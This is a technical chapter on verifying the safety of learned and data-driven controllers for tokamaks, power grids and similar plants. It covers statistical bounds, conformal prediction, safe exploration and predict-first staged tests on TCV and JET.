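A supervisor can also change the objectives of all the controllers. *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (Vu, Felici and colleagues, 2020) describes one built for TCV. The supervisor rates the danger of each off-normal event, such as an instability or an actuator near its limit, and selects a type of response: normal operation, recovery, a backup plan, or one of two irreversible responses, soft shutdown and disruption mitigation.

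In their demonstration, the operators raised the gas flow to push the plasma towards its density limit. As the plasma got closer, the supervisor slowed the rise in gas flow and added heating, then froze the gas flow and requested maximum heating. The supervisor was due to start a soft shutdown at a third threshold, but the plasma disrupted before reaching it. The team wanted to approach the limit slowly to study it, so this was not a full test of disruption avoidance, but the shutdown threshold was still too close to the limit to help.

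If a disruption is unavoidable, a tokamak can inject a large amount of gas, which radiates the plasma's heat away more evenly and speeds up the decay of the current. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus*, give enough measurements to work out the time budget:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Measure, predict and issue the command | under 1 ms, with rare exceptions |
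| From the trigger to the collapse in temperature | about 5 ms |
| From the trigger to the start of the current's decay | about 13 ms |
| Minimum warning that counts as a success | 15 ms |

The whole chain takes about 14 of the 15 ms, including 0.5 ms for the valve to open. The plasma's response times come from a single discharge whose temperature was stable before the injection. Zhou and colleagues do not report how much the gas would reduce the damage from a disruption already developing.

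Zhou and colleagues' neural predictor gave timely warnings for 42 of 51 disruptions and raised false alarms in 18 of 109 normal discharges (16.5%). The false-alarm rate was 7.2% in an earlier test that randomly mixed discharges from different periods, which they note makes the training and test data more alike. Like the controller, the monitor has a training regime, and its performance can fall as the machine changes.

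Almost a third of the test discharges disrupted, which makes the predictor look more useful than it would be in routine operation. According to *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026), about 3–4% of routine discharges disrupted at JET, a large European tokamak. At a rate of 3.5%, a thousand discharges would produce about 29 correct warnings and 159 false ones. By the earlier inequality, the system would then be worth using only if each timely warning prevented at least 5.5 times the loss caused by a false alarm. At the test's disruption rate, the warning would need to prevent only 0.43 times that loss.

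### When there is no quick safe state

A fallback controller for a robot arm can often stop the arm where it is, but one for a power grid has to keep the grid running, because switching it off causes the blackout that the controller is supposed to prevent. If a line is overloaded, disconnecting it can overload others, and doing nothing leaves the overload in place. The fallback controller has to move the grid to a safe working state, which may require generators that can change their output only gradually.

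Shutting down a large plasma is slow because of the magnetic energy of its current, which Fitzpatrick puts at about 2 GJ for ITER in *A simple model of current ramp down in the ITER tokamak* (2026). Van Mulders and Sauter (2026), in *On the timescales of controlled termination of tokamak plasmas*, estimate the time needed to reduce the current to a fifth as

$$\tau = \frac{L_i}{R}$$

where $L_i$ is the plasma's internal inductance, which measures how much magnetic energy its current stores inside it, and $R$ its electrical resistance. Large, hot plasmas have a low resistance, so their currents decay slowly.

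| Tokamak | Controlled ramp-down |
|---|---|
| TCV | 0.033 s |
| JET | 2.87 s |
| ITER | 63.2 s |
| DEMO, a planned demonstration power plant | 166.9 s |

These times leave out the time needed to end the fusion burn. A faster ramp-down makes current flow backwards near the plasma's edge. Fitzpatrick finds that a 60-second ramp-down is feasible on ITER if the plasma is hot enough at the start, but that a much faster one would probably cause a tearing instability and a disruption. *A Simple Model of Current Ramp-Up and Ramp-Down in Tokamaks* (2025) gives a minimum safe time of 14.7 seconds for ITER. Van Mulders and Sauter reply that this figure relies on shrinking the plasma against the wall, and nobody has yet shown that ITER's wall and shape control would allow it.

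*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* states that 50–100 ms of warning is enough to end a plasma gracefully. That may be true on TCV, but even the most optimistic estimate for ITER is about 15 seconds. With only 100 ms, the remaining option is to inject material and cause a less damaging disruption. The *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023) calls an effective mitigation system the top priority for ITER, but it would have to be a last resort. *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) calculates that even one disruption a month would mean that fewer than one in a thousand pulses disrupted.

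A fallback controller that shuts ITER down gently would have to control the plasma for about a minute, starting in the conditions that made the learned policy unreliable. Engineers would therefore have to verify the fallback under those conditions as well, including any sensor or actuator fault that triggered the switch to it.

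## What can be guaranteed from data alone

For parts of a plasma or a turbulent flow, a record of past operation may be the only account of how the plant behaves. No finite record justifies a guarantee beyond itself. Suppose a plant $f$ fits every transition in the record and stays safe under a new policy. If that policy ever reaches a pair of state and command $(x^*,u^*)$ that the record does not contain, one can write down a second plant:

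$$f'(x,u) = \begin{cases} \text{an unsafe state} & \text{close to } (x^*,u^*) \\ f(x,u) & \text{everywhere else} \end{cases}$$

Suppose two plants differ only in a region that contains no recorded pair, and a policy is safe on one but unsafe on the other. Both plants would have produced the same record, so any method that uses only the record must give the same result for both. A method that never approved an unsafe policy would have to reject every policy that leaves the record. The same problem arises if the change is gradual, because a smooth function can pass through every recorded point and still reach a dangerous value between them.

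Every guarantee outside the data rests on an assumption that rules out $f'$. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) puts this in general terms. It starts from an assumed class of plants and keeps every plant that could have generated the data. The data are enough to certify a controller only if it works on all the plants that remain.

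The toy plant $x_{k+1}=1.1x_k+0.4u_k$ shows how this works. Its operator always chose $u_k=-0.5x_k$, so the record contains only transitions with $x_{k+1}=0.9x_k$. If we assume that the plant has the form $x_{k+1}=ax_k+bu_k$, the record tells us that $a-0.5b=0.9$ and nothing more. Under a new controller $u_k=-gx_k$, each step multiplies the state by

$$a - gb = 0.9 + (0.5-g)\,b$$

Since $b$ could be any number, only $g=0.5$, the controller the operator already uses, is certain to be stable. If an engineer also knows that the actuator pushes in the positive direction with a strength of at most 1, then $0<b\le1$, and every $g$ between 0.4 and 2.4 is stable on all the remaining plants. The record is unchanged, so the wider range comes entirely from what the engineer knows about the actuator.

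### Repeated independent trials

The weakest useful assumption is that test runs are independent draws from the conditions the controller will meet in service. If the controller fails with probability $p$ in each run, it completes $n$ runs without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

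| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To show with 95% confidence that a tokamak controller fails in fewer than one discharge in 1,000, operators would need about 2,995 discharges without a failure. At 20 discharges a day, that would take 150 days, and any change to the policy or the machine would restart the count. One failure in 50 runs, instead of none, raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 5.8% to 9.1%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the general form of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson bound, to certify learned policies at set levels of sensor and command noise.

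Some reliability engineers use fewer runs. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to demonstrate 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The formula above requires 22, so the smaller number must depend on some further assumption.

In practice, trials are often not independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, warns that shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation can make trials correlated. Twenty discharges in one session with the same sensor calibration are closer to one test of that calibration than to twenty.

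Choosing a policy by its test results also invalidates the bound. Suppose a team tests 100 policies 50 times each, and every policy has a true failure rate of 5.8%. Each has a 5% chance of passing all 50 tests, so the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If the team deploys that policy, it cannot claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5.8%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about choosing the most ambitious policy whose estimated risk looks acceptable. Testing the chosen policy again on new runs is a simple but expensive remedy.

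A bound on the failure rate calculated from tests covers only the conditions that the tests sampled. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) argues that a count supports a definite claim only together with its sampling rule, the behaviour tested and the criterion for an error. If no condition is more than 50 times as common in service as in the tests, a failure rate of 0.1% in the tests implies a rate of at most 5% in service. If a condition such as a stuck power supply never occurred in the tests, no multiple of the test failure rate bounds the risk in service.

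### Smoothness

Another way to rule out $f'$ is to assume that the plant's response cannot change too sharply. Let $z=(x,u)$ stand for a state and command together, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant for the plant. If the nearest recorded point $z_i$ is a distance $d$ away, then

$$\|f(z)-f(z_i)\| \le L\,d$$

In the toy record, the state 0.5 with the command −0.25 led to 0.45. Suppose an engineer wants to try −0.5 from the same state and knows that changing the command by $d$ moves the next state by at most $d$. The next state must then lie between 0.20 and 0.70. The true value is 0.35, while the earlier surrogate with the wrong sign predicts 0.54. The bound does not show which way the actuator pushes, but it widens as the command moves away from the recorded one.

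The main obstacle is the amount of data required. With ten variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has about $10^{10}$ points. A controller that recorded 10,000 new grid points a second, the command rate of the TCV policy, would need 12 days of continuous plasma to collect them. Even then, a state in the middle of a grid cell would be about 0.16 from the nearest data. Real plants operate in only a small part of such spaces, so a record can be dense there, but it is least dense around the unusual states that a guarantee is supposed to cover.

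The other obstacle is estimating $L$. For any two recorded points, $L$ is at least the difference in response divided by the distance between them, but the plant's response may be steeper where nobody has measured. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that, unless the data cover every possible input, they can give only a lower confidence bound on $L$. *On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems* (2024) estimates a separate constant around each data point from its neighbours. This makes the bounds tighter, but each local estimate can still be too low for the same reason.

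For some plants no useful $L$ exists. In a power grid, a tiny increase in load can make protection equipment disconnect an overloaded line, which changes every power flow in the grid at once. Plasmas near an instability and fluid flows about to separate respond continuously, but they can respond so sharply that any valid $L$ would make the bound too loose to be useful.

### Gaussian processes and safe exploration

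A Gaussian process, the kind of model that Sonker and colleagues used to correct tearing predictions between discharges, gives a mean prediction $\mu(z)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(z)$ that grows away from the data. Under suitable assumptions, one can choose a factor $\beta$ such that

$$|f(z)-\mu(z)| \le \beta\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for all } z, \text{ with probability at least } 1-\delta$$

Algorithms for safe exploration use this bound to tune controllers on a running plant. Here $z$ is a set of controller settings, $f(z)$ is the measured performance, and $h$ is the lowest acceptable performance. Such an algorithm starts from settings known to be safe and tries new ones only where $\mu(z)-\beta\sigma(z)\ge h$. Each result reduces the uncertainty about nearby settings, which may allow the algorithm to try more settings.

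In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) identify the factor $\beta$ as the weak point. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation of the most popular family of these algorithms replaced the theoretically valid $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, usually $\beta=2$, which voids the guarantee. In their simulations, such rules led to significant violations of the bound even in fairly benign cases.

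A valid $\beta$ requires an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is relative to the Gaussian process's assumptions. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive this limit from ordinary engineering knowledge, and setting it too low also caused safety violations. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm from data with statistical guarantees and test their algorithm on a real inverted pendulum. By the impossibility argument, such an estimate needs some further assumption about the function, and that assumption must still be justified.

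Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety only on a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on the measurement noise. A measured performance $y_i$ at settings $z_i$ then implies

$$f(z) \ \ge\ y_i - E - L\,\|z-z_i\|$$

For example, if a setting scored 10, the noise is at most 0.5, $L$ is 5 and the minimum is 7, the engineer may move up to $(10-0.5-7)/5=0.5$ units away. The engineer still uses the Gaussian process to choose which permitted setting to try, but an error in it can no longer make a trial unsafe. An engineer can sometimes get $L$ from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, which is an advantage over the norm. If neither is available, the engineer has no trustworthy $L$ with which to start this method.

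All these algorithms also need a safe starting point. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) assumes one, along with a known way to return the plant to its starting region. The second assumption is reasonable for a pendulum on a bench but much harder to meet for a burning plasma.

### Linear plants and Willems' lemma

Assuming that the plant is linear is much stronger, and it gives much more in return. As Yu, Talebi and colleagues (2021), in *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control*, put it, Willems' fundamental lemma says that one can obtain all trajectories of a linear, time-invariant plant from a finite number of measured ones. Let $u^d$ and $y^d$ be the recorded commands and measurements, and let $H_L(\cdot)$ be a matrix whose columns are all the windows of $L$ consecutive steps in a record. (Here $L$ is a number of steps, not a Lipschitz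 constant.) A sequence of commands $\bar u$ and measurements $\bar y$ over $L$ steps is possible on the plant exactly when some list of weights $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\begin{bmatrix} H_L(u^d)\\ H_L(y^d)\end{bmatrix}\alpha = \begin{bmatrix}\bar u\\ \bar y\end{bmatrix}$$

Every possible future trajectory is a weighted sum of segments of past trajectories. A controller can therefore search over the weights $\alpha$ for the best future trajectory without fitting a model.

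The lemma requires a controllable plant, meaning that the commands can steer every part of the state, and a persistently exciting input, meaning one varied enough that no fixed linear formula always gives one command in a window from the others. The toy operator's commands fail the second requirement because each was 0.9 times the one before. If there is no noise, two transitions from the same state under different commands are enough to determine $a$ and $b$. For example, if the state 1 leads to 0.90 under a command of −0.5 and to 0.94 under −0.4, then $0.1b=0.04$, so $b=0.4$ and $a=1.1$. Adding a small random signal to the operator's commands would have exposed the surrogate's wrong sign at once.

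In an example from Schoellig and colleagues, a vehicle has to reach a target position. On flat ground, where the dynamics are linear, the lemma requires 51 recorded steps. With far fewer, the controller's optimisation problem had no solution. With 51, the controller matched one that had the exact model, and more data didn't improve it. On bumpy ground with measurement noise, the controller needed more data to stabilise the vehicle, and some error remained no matter how long the record was.

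A record can also fit a linear model perfectly even though the plant is nonlinear outside the recorded range. If operators excite a heating system only above its minimum power, the record is identical to that of a system with no minimum. Such a minimum contributed to the failure of the cautious tearing controller on DIII-D. Safety limits may also prevent operators from exciting the plant enough. Combining several short recordings can partly address this, because none of them has to be varied enough by itself.

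### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction needs neither linearity nor smoothness. It assumes exchangeability, which means that the past runs and the new one could have occurred in any order with equal probability. To bound a surrogate's error, engineers proceed as follows:

1. They fit the surrogate to one part of the data and set aside $n$ other runs for calibration.
2. For each calibration run, they calculate a score $s_i$, such as the largest prediction error at any time in the run.
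3. They sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $q$, with $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new run, they state that the error will not exceed $q$.

With 200 calibration runs and $\alpha=0.1$, $q$ is the 181st smallest score. The proof takes one line. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so

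$$\Pr[s_{\text{new}}\le q]\ \ge\ \frac{k}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

This probability is called the coverage. It holds for any surrogate, even a bad one, because a bad surrogate has a large $q$. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the method to a surrogate that forecasts how a plasma evolves.

For $\alpha=0.001$ the method needs 999 calibration runs, compared with 2,995 for the zero-failure bound, but its guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. To be 95% confident that a threshold set at the largest of $n$ scores has a true miss rate below one in 1,000, an engineer needs $0.999^n\le0.05$, which again means 2,995 runs.

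Coverage is also an average over new runs. If a tenth of discharges are strongly heated, a threshold with 90% coverage may fail in all of them and hold in all the others.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes the simplest way to guarantee coverage for predictions over several steps, which is to divide the allowed misses among the steps. For 95% coverage over 50 steps, each step would need 99.9% coverage. Scoring whole runs, as in the procedure above, avoids this stricter requirement on each step.

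### When the controller changes the data

A new controller produces different kinds of runs, so its runs are not exchangeable with the old ones. If the distribution of scores shifts by $\epsilon$ (the largest change in the probability of any event), coverage can fall from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha-\epsilon$. A controller designed with a conformal bound can itself cause this shift, because the bound determines the controller, which determines the errors.

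How bad this can get is clear from an example by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. The true plant is $\dot x=-(1+x)u$, the model is $\dot x=u$, and the plant is safe while $x\ge0$. The calibration runs last 2 seconds, start between 0 and 1, and use the constant command $u=-0.3$, which raises $x$. All of them are safe. The 90% bound on the model's error comes out at about 1.34. A safety filter then uses the model with this margin and requires

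$$u \ \ge\ 1.34 - 0.5x$$

The model predicts that a positive command raises $x$, but on the real plant it lowers $x$. Every run under the filter therefore becomes unsafe, and the error exceeds the nominal 90% bound in every run. More calibration runs under the old command would not help.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a shift by weighting each old run by the ratio of its probability under the new conditions to its probability under the old. This restores the coverage guarantee if engineers know the ratios, but coverage can degrade if they estimate them. If the new controller does things the old one never did, no finite weight exists for that behavior.

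Adaptive versions raise the threshold after each miss and lower it slightly after each success:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\alpha=0.1$, one miss raises the threshold by as much as nine successes lower it, so the long-run miss rate settles near 10% even if conditions change. However, the method guarantees nothing about any particular moment. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, obtain this kind of long-run coverage for a simulated quadcopter whose neural network adapts in flight. *Neural Barriers* (2026) recalibrates a weighted version during operation, and in its experiments coverage was too low at the start and improved later. Early misses may be acceptable for a drone flying well clear of obstacles,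 but in a tokamak the first miss may cause a disruption.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead update the controller in rounds. If the margin in one round is $r_j$ and the calibrated threshold under that controller is $q_j$, the next margin has to satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ \ge\ q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j|$$

where $\kappa$ limits how much the model's error can grow when the margin changes. They tested this on a simulated vehicle crossing a maze of 17 obstacles, with 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs per round and a target of 90%.

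| Method | Coverage achieved |
|---|---|
| Calibrate once, before deployment | 66.8% |
| Recalibrate each round, no allowance for the change | 87.2% |
| Recalibrate with the allowance | 99.8% |

The vehicle hit nothing under any of the three methods, so the test shows that coverage can fail in closed loop but not that this causes accidents. The last figure also suggests that the margin is rather cautious. Calibrating once worked well in a second test, on an inverted pendulum. That test came from *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025), which introduced this use of conformal bounds. The deeper limitation is that deriving $\kappa$ requires Lipschitz constants for the true plant. The method therefore assumes exchangeability within a round and smoothness between rounds.

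Prinster and colleagues use weights to limit how far a new policy may depart from a safe one, by capping the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to any action. They calibrate the cap on the safe policy's data. This works because the designer knows both policies exactly, even if nobody knows the plant. It also requires a stationary environment and a safe policy that sometimes takes the actions the new policy would take. The toy operator responds to each state in only one way, so it provides no such data. The ratios also multiply over a long run, so a ratio of 1.1 per command becomes 117 after 50 commands. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on tasks including medical question answering and molecule design, but not on a physical plant.

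### Making exchangeability true by sampling

Engineers can sometimes create exchangeability by choosing at random what to check. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) does this for power grids. A fast linear formula estimates which single-line outages would overload another line. At each operating point, the method solves the full equations for a random sample of outages and uses the results to decide which of the rest it can skip. Because the sample comes from the current operating point, a change in the controller cannot make it outdated.

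Manoharan allowed at most 15% of the skipped outages to cause an overload, with 90% confidence. On a stressed model grid with 1,354 buses, the results were:

| Rule for skipping outages | Skipped outages that cause an overload | Outages solved in full |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the linear formula | 33.5% | 1% |
| Threshold calibrated on past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Random audit at each operating point | 1.1% | 47% |

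An adaptive threshold could not get below about 50% on this grid. In the stressed regime, the formula predicted no overload for 97% of a group of outages that all caused an overload, so no threshold on its output could separate those outages from the safe ones.

The guarantee is still much weaker than the N-1 standard, which allows no dangerous outages. Tightening the limit to 1% would require a sample of at least 230 outages with no overloads. A 118-bus grid has only 173 possible outages, so the method checks all of them and saves no work. The method also needs a trusted solver to check the sample. For a plant without trusted equations, that check would require experiments on the plant itself.

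### Physical checks that need only part of the equations

Some laws hold even if nobody can write down the full dynamics. The energy $W$ stored in a plasma cannot rise by more than the heating supplies:

$$W(t_2) \ \le\ W(t_1) + \int_{t_1}^{t_2} P_{\text{heat}}\,dt$$

Checking an energy reading against the heating power needs no theory of turbulence. Suppose the total heating, including any from fusion reactions, is 50 MW. If the reading rises by 50 MJ in a hundredth of a second, the sensor must be wrong, because the heating supplied only 0.5 MJ in that time. If the same bias builds up over 100 seconds, the reading can pass the check throughout. A sudden fall of 50 MJ can also pass, because a real instability can expel energy quickly. In the simulation by Choi and colleagues, a negative bias of that size was more dangerous than a positive one, because it led the policy to raise the true energy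 above its target.

Mass and current balances work similarly. The current entering a substation must equal the current leaving it, regardless of what software the nearby inverters run, so a faulty meter shows up as an imbalance. These checks can prove a reading or prediction wrong, but passing them doesn't prove it right. Malik recommends building learned components into systems that enforce physical constraints, but the safety filter in Malik's study had the complete power-flow equations, which rule out far more than a single balance does.

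Actuator limits provide a different kind of assurance by bounding how much a bad policy can do before someone intervenes. A generator that can change its output by 10 MW a minute can shift at most 20 MW in two minutes, whatever the command. In the toy example, a limit on the actuator's strength and a known direction made it possible to certify a range of controllers instead of just one.

Redundant sensors help only if engineers know how their readings should relate. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, prove this for records that an attacker may have altered. Suppose two sensors measured $y_1$ and $y_2$, and nobody altered the record. The record would be the same if the second sensor had measured $y_1+y_2$ and someone had subtracted $y_1$ from its stored values. No test on the record alone can distinguish the two cases, even if the operators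 know that at most one channel is corrupt. Adding more sensors doesn't remove the problem if engineers don't know what those sensors measure.

Three thermometers on the same pipe are a different case, because the engineer knows they should agree, and that knowledge is a small piece of a governing equation. An accidental fault is also unlikely to imitate a plausible plant as precisely as an attacker could, so redundancy is more useful in ordinary operation than the proof might imply. Redundancy does not protect against a fault that all the sensors share, such as a common calibration error.

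### A second learned model as a checker

If no trusted equations exist, a designer might train a second model to check the policy's commands. If each of two models misses 5% of dangerous commands and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of dangerous commands will be missed by both. Different kinds of models sometimes make different errors. Abbate and colleagues, for instance, got better predictions outside the training data by averaging a neural network's predictions with those of physics-based predictors.

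The objection to using two models, as with ensembles, is that models trained on the same records can share their errors. If each model misses 5% of cases and four out of five of those misses are common to both, the pair still misses 4%. Giving the second network a different architecture does not supply information missing from the data.

A checker can also lose any independence it had if designers keep adjusting the policy until the checker approves it. They are then optimising against both models, and the policy can end up relying on predictions that both get wrong. Designers can reduce this risk by withholding the checker until the policy is final, and by giving the checker different sensors and data from deliberately varied commands.

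Disagreement between a learned checker and the model it checks is therefore a good reason to reject a command or test it further, but agreement is weak evidence of safety unless someone has measured how often both fail together. A literature search in late 2026 found no such measurement for a controller of a plasma, flow or grid. To confirm a joint miss rate below 0.25% with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test about 1,200 commands known to be dangerous, and at least one of the models would have to catch each of them. Without trusted equations, they would have to learn which commands are dangerous from the plant itself.

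## Widening the permitted range through staged tests

If only the plant itself can reveal how it behaves in new conditions, operators can approach those conditions in small steps and use a fitted model to predict each step in advance. This practice, called predict-first testing, works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers choose a small step beyond the tested range, such as 10% more plasma current.
2. They write down the predicted range for each important quantity, and the results that would make them stop.
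3. They run the test and compare the measurements with the predictions.
4. If the two agree, they retrain the model on the new data and plan the next step. If they disagree, the engineers go no further until they can explain why.

Testers have to write down their predictions before each test because it is easy to adjust a model to fit a known result. The predicted ranges also have to be narrow enough that the result would probably fall outside them if the model were wrong.

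Test pilots extend an aircraft's permitted speed in a similar way, called envelope expansion. One danger is flutter, a vibration of the wings or tail that grows by itself above a certain speed. At each new speed, the crew shakes the structure slightly and measures how quickly the vibration dies away. They fly faster only if this damping matches the prediction and leaves a margin. A pilot who sees the damping fall can slow down to a speed already tested, but many other plants can't return to a tested state so quickly. Aviation also relies on fitted models. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* that aircraft control and simulation mainly use aerodynamic models derived from flight tests, not from fluid simulations.

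### Ending a discharge on TCV

Wang and colleagues used predict-first testing for ramp-downs. Lowering the current removes the energy that makes disruptions harmful, but it also pushes the plasma towards several stability limits. One is the density limit, which physicists express through the Greenwald fraction:

$$f_{GW} = \frac{\bar n\,\pi a^2}{I_p}$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average density in units of $10^{20}$ particles per cubic metre, $a$ the minor radius in metres and $I_p$ the current in megaamperes. The limit is about 1. If density and radius stay the same, reducing the current from 140 to 112 kA raises the fraction from 0.8 to 1.0, so the current can't fall much faster than the plasma loses particles.

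Their model combines known physics with learned parts. The stored energy $W$ follows an energy balance,

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\frac{W}{\tau_E} + P_{\text{ohmic}} - P_{\text{radiated}} + P_{\text{external}}$$

where $\tau_E$ measures how long the plasma holds its heat. A fitted power law gives $\tau_E$, and a neural network multiplies it by a correction between 0.75 and 1.25. The network can therefore never change $\tau_E$ by more than 25%, although the power law itself could still be wrong in new conditions. Other networks predict the radiated power and how fast the plasma would drift vertically without control.

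Wang and colleagues trained the model on 311 past discharges. Only five of these were in the relevant high-performance range, and their ramp-downs were incomplete. On 131 held-out discharges, prediction errors were mostly within tens of percent but could be large in the worst 5% of cases.

The team then used reinforcement learning to design the ramp-downs offline. The policy's only input was time, $u = \pi(t)$, so its output was a fixed plan for the plasma's current, shape and beam power, which the team programmed into TCV's conventional control system. Engineers could inspect the whole plan before the discharge, but the plan couldn't adapt if something broke. The model could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second on one graphics card, so training could cover many variations in the plasma's starting state and behaviour. The goal was to reach a current of 40 kA and an energy of 0.5 kJ quickly,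 and the reward penalised a plan if more than 5% of its simulated runs broke a limit.

| Discharge | Starting current | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two with the original plan | 140 kA | Disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kJ |
| 1st optimised | 140 kA | Reached the goal, then disrupted; an old software fault had disturbed position control |
| 2nd and 3rd | 140 kA | Spent on finding the software fault |
| 4th | 140 kA | Disrupted after losing vertical stability |
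| 5th to 7th | 140 kA | Ended at low current and energy |
| 8th and 9th | 170 kA | Ended below 40 kA without disrupting |

The fourth discharge failed because the plan was too sensitive to small position errors. The vertical instability would have been tolerable if the plasma had been exactly in its planned position, but a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the instability grow about ten times as fast.

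Wang and colleagues then added random gap errors to the training. The new plan shrank the plasma less, which probably helped because the plasma stayed closer to the outer wall, and a nearby wall slows vertical motion. In the sixth discharge, similar gap errors had little effect. With no position error, the failed plan was more stable than the new one, so it would have looked better in a simulation without such errors. The disruption that revealed this was tolerable on TCV, but one might not be on a larger machine.

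Retraining also made the ramp-downs faster. The plan for the fourth discharge held the current up at first to let the density fall, whereas the plan for the seventh reduced the current immediately. Retraining the model and redesigning the plan took less than ten hours on one graphics card.

### The step to 170 kA

The last two discharges raised the starting current by about 20%, to 170 kA. The records contained no ramp-down at this current with such high pressure and density, though they evidently included plasmas with higher currents at lower performance. The model also had some relevant physics built in, such as the formula for how the edge safety factor falls as the current rises.

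In the second attempt, most measurements fell within the predicted ranges, and the predictions of stored energy and density were accurate. The largest errors came from poor control of the plasma's shape. In the first attempt, a heating beam lost power and a tearing instability was present from the start. The model included neither, and the measurements were further from the predictions. The plasma still ended without a disruption, but by the procedure above, the prediction failed. This result did not justify a higher current, so it was right to repeat the test at 170 kA.

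The agreement in the second attempt is also somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the uncertainties behind the predictions were large. For example, the factor that scaled radiated power had a standard deviation of 50%. Wang and colleagues also chose some of the distributions ad hoc.

Wang and colleagues compared the optimised discharges with the five earlier high-performance ones. Stored energy at the end was significantly lower in the optimised discharges (p = 0.0025 without the two debugging discharges). The improvement in final current was significant only when those two were excluded (p = 0.024, compared with 0.12 when they were included). Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and tokamaks drift, for instance as the condition of the wall changes. Because the optimised discharges came later, drift could explain part of the difference. The plans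 were simple, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones.

### A threshold between two steps

Staged testing assumes that one step is informative about the next. The toy plant $x_{k+1}=1.1x_k+0.4u_k$ shows how this can fail. Suppose an engineer tests the two-neuron policy, whose commands never exceed 0.5 in size, from starting points further and further from zero:

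| Start | After one step | Movement towards zero | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.45 | 0.05 | Recovers |
| 1.7 | 1.67 | 0.03 | Recovers |
| 1.9 | 1.89 | 0.01 | Recovers |
| 2.1 | 2.11 | −0.01 | Diverges |

The movement towards zero shrinks steadily, and a straight line through the first two values reaches zero at 2.0, exactly where the threshold lies. An engineer who recorded only the outcomes would miss this trend and see three successes and then a failure. Flight crews measure damping to detect the same kind of trend. The method works only if some measurable quantity changes gradually as the system approaches the threshold. It would not work for a power line that disconnects at its protection limit, because the line behaves normally until then.

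On JET, a modest increase in plasma current made disruptions much more common. Wang and colleagues cite figures from its high-performance campaign, where raising the current from 3.0 to 3.5 MA (about 15%, by their rounding) increased the share of discharges that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%. Frigione, Garzotti and colleagues (2025), in *Preparation and Execution of final Deuterium Tritium Campaigns at JET*, put the share at 3.5 MA at around 60% and say that disruptions near the operating limits are hard to predict. Two currents are too few to distinguish a sharp threshold from a steep slope, but the step was smaller, in relative terms, than the one on TCV. If half of all ramp-downs at 170 kA on TCV disrupted, two successes in a row would still happen a quarter of the time.

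Increasing one variable in stages also reveals little about the effect of changing another. *Development of high-current baseline scenario for high deuterium–tritium fusion performance at JET* (Garzotti, Frigione and colleagues, 2025) describes how JET's operators raised the current in stages with deuterium fuel and achieved a steady five-second plasma at 3.5 MA. The same kind of plasma lasted at most 2.5 seconds with tritium and at most three with a deuterium–tritium mixture. The heavier fuel stayed in the plasma longer, so the density kept rising. The edge bursts that normally expel tungsten died away, and the plasma radiated more and more of its energy until it collapsed.

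The predictions made beforehand were right about the peak fusion power, which reached 8.3 MW. But the models could not calculate transport at the plasma's edge, so the modellers had assumed a steady density there, as in deuterium. The discharges ended because that density did not stay steady. Engineers who compare predictions with measurements should check that the model predicts whatever is most likely to end the run, rather than taking it as an input.

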